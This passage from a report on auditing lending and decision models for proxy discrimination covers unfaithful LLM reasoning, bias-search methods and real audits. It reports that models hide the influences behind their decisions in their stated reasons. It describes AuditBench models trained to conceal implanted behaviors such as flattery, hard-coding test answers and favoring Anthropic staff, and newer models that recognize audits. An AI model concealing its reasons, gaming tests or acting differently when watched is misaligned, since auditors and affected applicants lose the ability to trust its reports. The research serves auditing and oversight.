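The unfairness did not persist once the model was gone. In the second set of ten listings, the researchers found no significant differences between any of the groups. Goyal and colleagues mistakenly cite this study as evidence that explanations led to less fair decisions even after people lost access to them. Wang and colleagues suggest that ten listings may have been too few for participants to learn the model's patterns, especially since they weren't told how their bids had turned out. A loan officer who works with the same model for a year gets far more exposure and might well learn them.

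### Showing people a measure of bias

Readers who see only a chart of influential inputs must work out for themselves whether a model is biased. A more direct option is to show an estimate of the bias next to each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant parole. Each person made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a picture of the model's possible ethnic bias.

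With the picture, people's decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they worked alone, but only marginally less than with plain recommendations. The recommendations were deliberately balanced, so most of the benefit may have come from them rather than from the explanation.

The researchers generated the displayed bias with a random number generator, so it didn't describe any real model. This is a reasonable way to test how people react to a warning, but it can't show whether they would judge a model correctly. The picture concerned only ethnicity, yet sex bias was also lower than when people worked alone. The balanced advice could have caused this, or the picture could have reminded people to be fair in general.

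These results are more encouraging than those of the lending and bidding experiments, perhaps partly because of the data. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history across both sexes and both racial groups, so all four combinations of sex and race had the same reoffending rate. Participants therefore lost no accuracy by treating the groups alike. In the other two experiments, treating the groups alike meant ignoring a pattern that helped with the task. Lenders usually face this harder situation, since groups often differ in how reliably they repay.

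### From short online tasks to professional audits

Most participants in these experiments were lay people recruited online, and in three of the studies a typical session lasted 10 to 18 minutes. Professional auditors have more time and know what the law prohibits, so some of the results apply to them better than others.

If people can recognize a protected attribute in a chart after a few minutes' practice, compliance staff surely can too. The failure to notice the college is less informative about professionals, because the participants lacked the facts an auditor would normally collect. The bias disclosure was an adverse impact ratio, and the correlation disclosure was a table like those a test of proxy capacity produces. An auditor with both would be in the same position as the participants who had explanations and full disclosure, who became much more critical of the college model.

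In another respect, the lending experiment was easier than a real audit. Participants saw six facts about each applicant, and the names of some women's colleges are well known. A real credit model can have hundreds of inputs, and an auditor could easily overlook a proxy in a list that long, even with more time.

The findings about decisions matter more for loan officers than for auditors. An auditor doesn't approve or refuse individual applicants, so a tendency to follow the model's advice would not directly affect the audit. But that tendency is a serious concern for a lender that relies on its staff to catch a model's biased recommendations, because explanations could make the staff less likely to catch them.

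Auditors may still be tempted to justify a model's use of a proxy. Participants decided that the women's colleges must be bad ones, and even experts such as Datta and colleagues suggested that business necessity could excuse their credit model's use of joblessness. Professional incentives could make this more or less likely, since an employer may want a model approved quickly but a missed violation can have serious consequences.

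The biggest difference may be that participants had only the explanation. In the lending experiment, they couldn't change an applicant's college and see whether the prediction changed. An auditor who can run that test only needs to suspect the right input after seeing the explanation, not reach the right verdict from it.

A more relevant experiment would give compliance staff some models that use a college flag and some that ignore it. One group would get explanations, another could run direct tests, and a third would have both. The researchers could give the same task to an AI assistant, which would easily remember which colleges are for women.

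## Language models that state reasons for their decisions

A lender could let a language model make the whole decision. A model that approves or refuses applications is a classifier, and it can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, which researchers call a chain of thought, may leave out factors that changed the decision.

To test this, the auditor submits the same application twice with one attribute changed, as in the direct test of Rule P's flag, and compares the decisions. When the decisions differ, the auditor checks whether the model's reasoning cites the attribute. If it doesn't, the attribute is an unverbalized bias.

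Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted a cue in a question, such as a suggested answer, and found that models almost never acknowledged it. Models also fail to acknowledge influences that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it called the show a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times in 30.

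One changed decision proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give two different answers to the same file. Across the 11 models in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average, which is within the 5% that the paper treats as noise. An auditor therefore needs many pairs and has to check whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

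### Hiring decisions under realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether language models favor some job candidates by race or gender. They used candidates' names to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, these instructions kept interview rates nearly equal between groups.

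They then added details that a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The differences grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always favoring Black over White candidates and women over men. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. The description of Meta's culture praised diversity, but removing those phrases had little effect.

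Reasoning before answering reduced bias only in some cases. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered just yes or no, and showed no measurable bias when they reasoned first. The bias returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymized résumés from Singapore, found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models. Those models favored Chinese- and Caucasian-associated men, so the direction of bias found with American names does not hold everywhere.

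Where decisions were biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and the model did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning in any of these cases.

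One of their experiments resembles the college flag. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymized résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, but that alone doesn't show that the models were using race, since colleges also differ in prestige and other ways.

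To test the explanation, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal values of four models with open weights. They ran each model on separate, artificial texts about Black and White people, and took the difference between the average internal values as a direction *u* that represents race. While the model was judging a résumé, they changed its internal values *v* to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. After this edit, every candidate sits at the same neutral point along the race direction. They did the same for gender. Differences in interview rates fell to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all of them. The edit also greatly reduced the preference for the Black colleges, even though the direction came from texts that had nothing to do with colleges.

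This is fairly strong evidence of proxy use. If neutralizing race makes the college stop mattering, the model was probably using the college because it reveals race. The evidence is not conclusive, because a direction learned from names could also carry associations such as social class. The same experiment on a lender's model could help show whether a flag matters only as a sign of sex or for other reasons.

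The edit modestly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 for the fourth. It also requires access to a model's internals. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of commercial models and edited open ones, so they did not show both results for any single model.

### Searching for influences nobody has listed

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for attributes that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. Their procedure, published in February 2026, needs only the model's answers:

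1. Software sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might matter, such as gender or formal writing. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes it. Another checks that nothing else has changed. This check eliminated 42% of the concepts.
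3. The tested model judges the original applications. The software drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
4. The tested model judges both versions. Where the decisions differ, GPT-5-mini checks whether the reasoning for either one cites the concept. The software drops concepts cited in more than 30% of these pairs.
5. A statistical test determines whether the changed decisions favor one version.

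The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where the decision stayed the same. If b applications pass only with the concept and c pass only without it, the test asks whether

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

is too far from zero to be chance. Suppose a language model judges 1,000 loan applications with and without the college flag, approving 15 only with the flag and 40 only without it. Then z is −3.4, and chance would produce an imbalance that large about once in 1,300 tries.

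That would be convincing if the flag were the only concept tested, but testing 100 harmless concepts at the usual 5% level will produce about five false positives. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of concepts (a Bonferroni correction). The flag passes with 50 concepts, where the threshold is 1 in 1,000, but fails with 100, where it is 1 in 2,000. The real searches typically tested 30 to 190 concepts per model. They began with 20 applications from each group and doubled the number at each stage, and the software stopped early when the evidence was already overwhelming or a significant result had become very unlikely. This cut the cost by about a third.

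The researchers applied the method to 1,336 hiring decisions that used Karvonen and Marks's résumés, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of the seven models had each unmentioned bias and how large that bias was, in percentage points of approval.

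| Applicants favored | Hiring | Loans | University admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Members of minority religions | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Proficient English speakers | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writers | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

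The results for English are perhaps the most relevant to an audit for unknown proxies, because English proficiency could stand in for national origin and nobody had told the software to look for it.

The largest bias in lending was a 6-point preference for minority applicants, shown by Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications, a janitor with a low credit score reported an income of $156,564 and asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the file described him as Caucasian, the model called the income inconsistent with his job, flagged possible fraud and denied the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

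### How much the results can bear

A third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, even though the biases are reported as significant. This happens because the intervals come from a formula for two separate groups of applicants, while the significance test compares two versions of the same application. Accounting for this pairing narrows the interval for the 6-point bias from 2.7 to 9.3 points to roughly 4.4 to 7.6.

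Strict testing affects which biases Arcuschin and colleagues report, and estimates that only just pass a strict test tend to be too high. This makes it doubtful that their effect sizes are lower bounds, which they claim on the grounds that strict testing suppresses borderline findings.

The 30% cutoff for mentions is a bigger problem, because some decisions change by chance, and the reasoning in those cases would not be expected to cite the concept. For Claude's ethnic preference, the reported effect size and significance level imply about 150 changed decisions out of 1,490, roughly 120 in favor of the minority version and 30 against it. The reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the changed decisions, or two or three cases, so this bias clearly went unmentioned.

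Claude's religious preference is less clear. The same calculation gives about 355 changed decisions out of 2,500, with 225 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, religion explains only about 95 of the 355. A model that cited religion every time it mattered, and never otherwise, would cite it in about 26% of the changed decisions and still count as not mentioning it. Claude's rate was 12.4%, so it may have disclosed the influence in as many as half of the cases where religion mattered. An auditor could estimate how often decisions change by chance by submitting identical files twice.

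The researchers also tested the method on planted biases by telling Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six secret biases because the software that detects mentions counted related financial terms as mentions of the concept. In five repeated searches on one model's loan decisions, the method found gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English four times.

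### What the search can miss

The method can find only concepts that o3 proposes after reading 30 applications. If one applicant in a hundred has some revealing feature, a random sample of 30 applications would contain no example 74% of the time. The search also tests one concept at a time, so it would miss a combination, such as the boys' school and the applicant's age, unless o3 proposed that combination. A human expert can add concepts to the list.

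Opposite effects can cancel out in McNemar's test. If a model approves 50 applicants only when they are described as women and 50 others only when they are described as men, b equals c and the test detects no effect, although the model relies on sex in 100 cases. This could easily happen in hiring if a model prefers women for some jobs and men for others, though the hiring task covered only software engineering.

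The software also excludes a concept that the model brings up only to dismiss, because it counts the dismissal as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this in loan decisions, for example by calling an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting." But a model can call an attribute irrelevant and still be influenced by it. For one race-related concept, Grok mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers and GPT-4.1 in 6%, so Grok's short list of unmentioned biases is not evidence that it is fairer.

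The software does not count citing a proxy as mentioning the group it stands for. If a model favored men and justified this by criticizing women's colleges, the software could report an unmentioned gender bias, even though an attentive reader would see the connection to gender.

The method can also miss small biases. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it reliably detects only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points when a fifth of decisions change between versions. It cannot determine whether an influence is legitimate. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to the user, as Datta and colleagues left it to their normative oracle.

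### When the reasons change but the decision does not

A test that counts only changed decisions will miss applicants who would be refused either way but for different stated reasons. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 applications. One version kept the original neighborhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other replaced it with a mostly White neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents, and models that refused an application had to choose from nine standard reasons.

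Three of the models refused the minority-neighborhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original neighborhood and 34.0% with the White one.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in decisions, but its reasons differed between the two versions of an application. When it refused both versions of an application from the same New York neighborhoods, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the White version. It chose "Other" 51% of the time for the original and 8% for the White version. A finance-specialized version of Llama cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in several states, although the applications contained no credit history.

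Agarwal and colleagues regard "Other" as a vague reason that applicants cannot easily contest. That is true, but none of the nine reasons mentions the neighborhood. If the neighborhood influenced the models, "Other" may have been the most accurate choice available. A better test would add "neighborhood" to the list and see whether the models choose it.

Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model then cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods. Asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1 points. The researchers did not use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

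### Newer models

The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Two 2026 audits include more recent models but collected only decisions, ratings or rankings, so they can show whether a bias persists but not whether a model would mention it.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

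In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and its interval excludes effects as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring.

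That is encouraging, but it would be premature to conclude that newer models have no such biases. The prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found that bias appeared only when they added realistic detail. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* also reports that most of the models favored women in their credit ratings.

Newer models also tend to recognize an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications side by side under different names and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A model that recognizes a test might write more careful reasons than it would for a real applicant, so an audit of stated reasons should use realistic files and show them one at a time.

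### Benchmarks for auditing tools

Auditors can use tools to question a model or examine its internal values, rather than rely on what it writes about its decisions. Some recent benchmarks measure how much these tools help.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors that it was trained not to admit. One model flatters its users, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the behavior. The agent succeeds if any guess is right.

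The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools, which use a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 52–58%. Tools that read or modify internal values helped somewhat on the easiest models but did worse than ordinary chat on the harder ones.

Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other runs the agent ignored a tool or pursued wrong ideas that the tool suggested. Participants in the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues had a similar problem with the charts that included the college.

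None of the 14 behaviors concerns a protected attribute. The closest is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. A tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one of the four versions and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggests that such tools could help an auditor find out which groups a model treats differently. But every model in the benchmark has an implanted behavior, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a model that has none. Ten guesses are also more than a regulator would accept. A benchmark for lending could implant a preference about colleges in some models and leave others unmodified.

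*Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what happens when the input changes, which is closer to the definition of reliance. An AI investigator finds unexpected behavior in a model's ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A second AI then reads the original conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change the behavior.

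Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read internal values, including sparse autoencoders, and none of them improved the predictions. For Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of the tools. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included the causal link in 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

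These were not decisions about people, and an edit counted as effective only if it changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points. The biases Arcuschin and colleagues found were between 1.5 and 6 points. The result is only indirect evidence about prohibited features, but it gives little reason to expect that these tools would reveal subtle reliance on one.

The study also found that models' own after-the-fact explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. Training a model on the results of past experiments made it better at predicting its own behavior, but a different model trained on the same results predicted that behavior equally well. The study found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior.

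Stated reasons may be more useful for loan applications. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations of their decisions about tabular data help predict their behavior, a result that Karvonen and colleagues contrast with their own. But an explanation can help predict decisions and still omit a prohibited feature. Someone told only that Rule P requires sufficient income would correctly predict 85.3% of its decisions and be wrong only about the 147 people it refuses because of the flag.

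## Audits of systems in use

Lenders do most testing of credit models internally, and outsiders seldom see the results. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by Black, Bogen and colleagues, draws on interviews with 35 fair-lending practitioners about how this testing works. According to Sharma's summary of the findings, lenders usually combine a judgment about each variable with ad hoc statistical checks for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis." Institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), some lenders rely on reading through the list of variables partly because they test few or none of them statistically for proxy risk.

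A reviewer who saw "women's college" among the inputs would probably remove it without any calculation, but would have little reason to question "campus account", even if the applicants with campus accounts were exactly those from women's colleges.

### First names and age

Upstart, a US online lending platform, describes a more formal test in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*. The test measures how well a variable predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, then within one demographic group. A variable that loses most of its predictive power within the group may be a proxy.

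Upstart's example is a model that receives first names and learns that people called James and Mary repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica. The first two names were the most common in the 1950s and the other two in the 1990s, so the names indicate age. Upstart gives no figures, but these invented repayment rates would fit:

| | James or Mary | Michael or Jessica |
|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 280 of 400 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
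| Younger applicants | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All applicants | 370 of 500 (74%) | 430 of 500 (86%) |

The names predict a 12-point difference in repayment among all applicants, but no difference within either the older or the younger group. The test therefore correctly identifies the names as a proxy for age.

The test examines one variable at a time, so it would miss the case of the boys' school that began admitting girls. Attendance and age would each keep most of their predictive power among men only or women only, but a model could combine the two to pick out older male graduates.

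The test would also miss a variable that a model learned to use from biased decisions. If applicants with the college flag repay as often as everyone else, the flag has no predictive power to lose, but a model trained to imitate past loan officers would still use it. Upstart considers the test's independence from the model an advantage, because the test can catch a proxy that the model might start using later. That independence also means that a pass reveals little about the model in use.

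Errors in the group data also weaken this test. Lenders know applicants' ages, but suppose Upstart had to estimate who was older, as it does with race, and guessed right 80% of the time regardless of name. Each estimated age group would then include both older and younger people, so the names would still predict a difference of almost 9 points within each group. A variable that works only as a proxy would keep nearly three quarters of its apparent predictive power.

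### An independent monitor at Upstart

Outsiders raised the first concerns about Upstart's use of educational data. KPBS (2020) reported that the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had applied for dozens of loans on Upstart's website as a 24-year-old New York financial analyst earning $50,000, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University, according to Protect Borrowers' *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*.

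This was a direct test of the kind that exposes Rule P, and it needed no help from the lender. It is good evidence that the college, or something Upstart derived from it, affected the price for this applicant. But the test can't show whether the college mattered because it reveals race. Upstart disputed the findings.

Upstart then agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) also signed, allowed the monitor to choose the tests after consulting the parties.

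Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. For example, suppose graduates earn an average of $50,000 at those colleges and $60,000 at others. The model would then treat a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $55,000 like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $66,000, because both are 10% above their group's average. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its reports cannot establish whether the earlier college variable was a proxy for race.

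The monitor had a faithful copy of the model, borrower data that included Upstart's estimates of race and sex, and a list of the variables. It first trained models to predict each protected attribute from all of Upstart's inputs. It measured their success by the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every member of a group with no false alarms. The figures for sex and age come from Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022).

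| Attribute | Guessing from group sizes | Best model using Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor judged the improvements for race and sex too small to matter. That finding alone would offer little reassurance, because the college flag could pass the same test. Guessing "woman" for everyone with the flag and "man" for everyone else gives an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

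The monitor also scored each variable by its information value. The usual formula is

information value = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the shares of the two groups that have a given value, and the sum runs over all the values. The flag would score 1.32, far above the monitor's threshold of 0.3. None of Upstart's variables scored above 0.1 for race or above 0.3 for sex, so it's unlikely that any single input was as revealing as the flag.

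A rare value could still go undetected. If 2% of Black applicants and 0.1% of others had attended a particular college, attendance would be as strong a sign of race as the flag is of sex, but it would add only about 0.06 to the information value. Grouping colleges by income makes this less likely, because a group usually contains many colleges.

Some variables scored above 0.3 for age. The monitor therefore trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without these variables. Removing them made at least one of the models slightly but significantly worse, so the monitor concluded that the variables do not predict repayment solely by indicating age.

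This is a sensible test, but its age groups are very broad. Among borrowers under 62, graduation year could still predict repayment by separating 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds. The monitor also defines a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its correlation with a protected attribute. A small remaining effect is evidence that the value does not come solely from that correlation, but it could still come largely from it.

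The proxy review used SHAP in only one step. For one category of nontraditional features, Upstart compared the average and median SHAP values for 100,000 older and younger applicants and reported that they were nearly identical. The monitor accepted this as a further sign that the features were not acting solely as proxies for age. The same check would expose Rule P, where the flag's average Shapley value is −0.13 for women and +0.13 for men. But it could miss a feature if the model penalizes some of its values that are common among older people and others that are common among younger people, because the averages could be equal. Another limitation is that the figures came from Upstart, the company under audit.

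After seeing the results for age, Upstart wrote down its policy of capping variables that grow with time and later tightened the policy for some nontraditional variables.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the monitor found no close proxies, but that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for concern. The monitor could not check whether the model internally combined harmless-looking inputs into a proxy, so this remains a possible cause of the gap. It also found a version of the model that would probably have reduced the gap with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but Upstart had already updated the original. The monitor and Upstart failed to agree on how much accuracy such an alternative may lose.

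### A college's default rate at Earnest

Massachusetts examined Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, with the powers of a state investigator. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to Goodwin's *Massachusetts Attorney General Settles with Student Loan Lender for Unlawful Practices* (2025). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, draws on Earnest's written policies and internal messages. Earnest denies the allegations.

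Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing used the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with identical finances could get different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. Staff had chosen the scorecard's variables and weights by hand, so investigators did not need an explanation tool to find that it used the default rate.

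Massachusetts alleges that the variable was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The document gives no figures for this disparity. The allegation concerns outcomes, not whether the default rate predicts repayment only by indicating race, so the case does not establish that it was a proxy in Upstart's sense. Earnest nonetheless agreed never to use the default rate or a college's rank in its models.

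Refused applicants could not rely on the reasons Earnest gave them. When employees declined an application, they chose reasons from a menu that at various times omitted some educational variables the models used. If the real reason was missing, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant without knowing how the model had reached its decision. Anyone who audited Earnest by collecting refusal letters could therefore have missed the college variables. A more accurate attribution method would not have helped if the menu did not list the variables it identified.

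The state also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model partly to replicate arbitrary decisions on earlier loans. Rule P could also arise from a model designed to replicate earlier decisions.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists had the most direct access to a model in the Rotterdam case. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a model with 315 inputs to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud, and it selected about 1,000 people a year on average for investigation. The training data counted unintentional violations as well as fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the system with Wired and other partners.

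Rotterdam gave the reporters the source code and a list of variables with their importance, and later the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the code behind the charts contained the data. The reporters never got the labels that recorded who had broken the rules.

The list of variables alone showed that the model received age, gender and about 20 measures of language. The city's importance scores ranked age first, with a score nearly three times that of the next variable. This explanation correctly identified age as a major influence, though an auditor would have tested it anyway.

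To measure reliance on gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, with everyone recorded as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for other variables. The results differed from a simple comparison of real people:

| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | average score 0.01 higher | average score almost 0.02 higher |
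| Being a parent | 1.7 times the expected share in the high-risk group | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group | more than 1.5 times as likely |

The comparison of real people understated the effect of gender because other inputs partly offset it. In artificial data modelled on the real data, men were slightly more likely to be in the high-risk group, even though being recorded as a woman raised a person's score. An auditor who looked only at outcomes in the artificial data would have got the direction of the bias wrong. For parents, most of the difference came from other inputs associated with having children.

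Many variables measured Dutch proficiency, so the reporters changed them all together. In this test, the model was 2.22 times as likely to put people with poor Dutch in the high-risk group as people with strong Dutch. This is a practical way to test related inputs, as long as the auditor knows which ones belong together.

The reporters could not establish from the model alone that language stands in for ethnicity, so they also relied on national statistics and a finding by a Dutch human rights body. In the statistics, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits. The human rights body had found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam eventually agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy.

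Without the labels, the reporters could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women or migrants than about others. Some of their altered records may also have described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. But they got mostly similar results with the artificial data. The direct test also shows a model's dependence on gender whether or not women break the rules more often.

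### What different kinds of access can show

The auditors did not need feature attributions to identify the main suspect feature in any of these audits. The college variables and the measures of gender and language had recognizable names, so the auditors could read them in a list or try changing them. Attributions might have been more useful for finding a proxy among hundreds of obscure inputs, but the auditors did not use them for that.

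The kind of access an auditor has limits the questions the audit can answer:

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting invented applications | whether changing a chosen input changes the offer | which other inputs matter, and how many real applicants they affect |
| Past decisions and group membership | whether approval rates differ between groups | which input causes the difference |
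| Past decisions, group membership and repayment | whether approved borrowers in one group repay more often than the lender predicted | how refused applicants would have repaid |
| The model and realistic data | how many decisions change when one input, or several together, change | whether the use of an input is justified |
| Internal documents | which inputs the lender chose, why, and what it tested | how large the effects are, unless the lender measured them |

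Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum have query access, the ability to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. The results come from the system itself, the method works for any type of model, and the owner does not have to reveal trade secrets. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. For example, queries could not have shown that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

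Query access seems a reasonable minimum, but querying through a public website is much more limited than querying the model directly. Upstart, for example, checks an applicant's credit report, so an outsider can easily change the college on an application but not the credit history. A regulator could require a lender to set up a test version that accepts any combination of inputs.

An auditor who has access to the model may still need to test the complete system. At Upstart, the model's risk estimates go into a pricing engine, and a borrower gets an offer only if the resulting interest rate is within a bank's limits. A small difference in estimated risk can therefore lead to a refusal at one bank and a slightly higher price at another. The advocacy group's invented applications tested these later steps, which an auditor could not do with the model file alone.

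### Why published cases are a biased sample

Published audits depend heavily on who is willing or forced to disclose a system. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam, which had already suspended its system, handed over its model. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes the more usual result. US agencies gave a privacy group contracts that called for tests of a fraud-detection system, but resisted releasing the results, in some cases by calling them proprietary. Ten years after Michigan launched its unemployment system, a lawyer who had represented people it wrongly accused still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

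The Upstart and Earnest lending cases are not a random sample. Upstart agreed to monitoring after public criticism, and Earnest disclosed its practices to a state investigator. According to a U.S. Senate review, both were among six companies that senators had already questioned about educational data. Lenders that find a proxy in their own models can remove it without telling anyone. These two cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common prohibited features are, or for concluding that most of them involve colleges.

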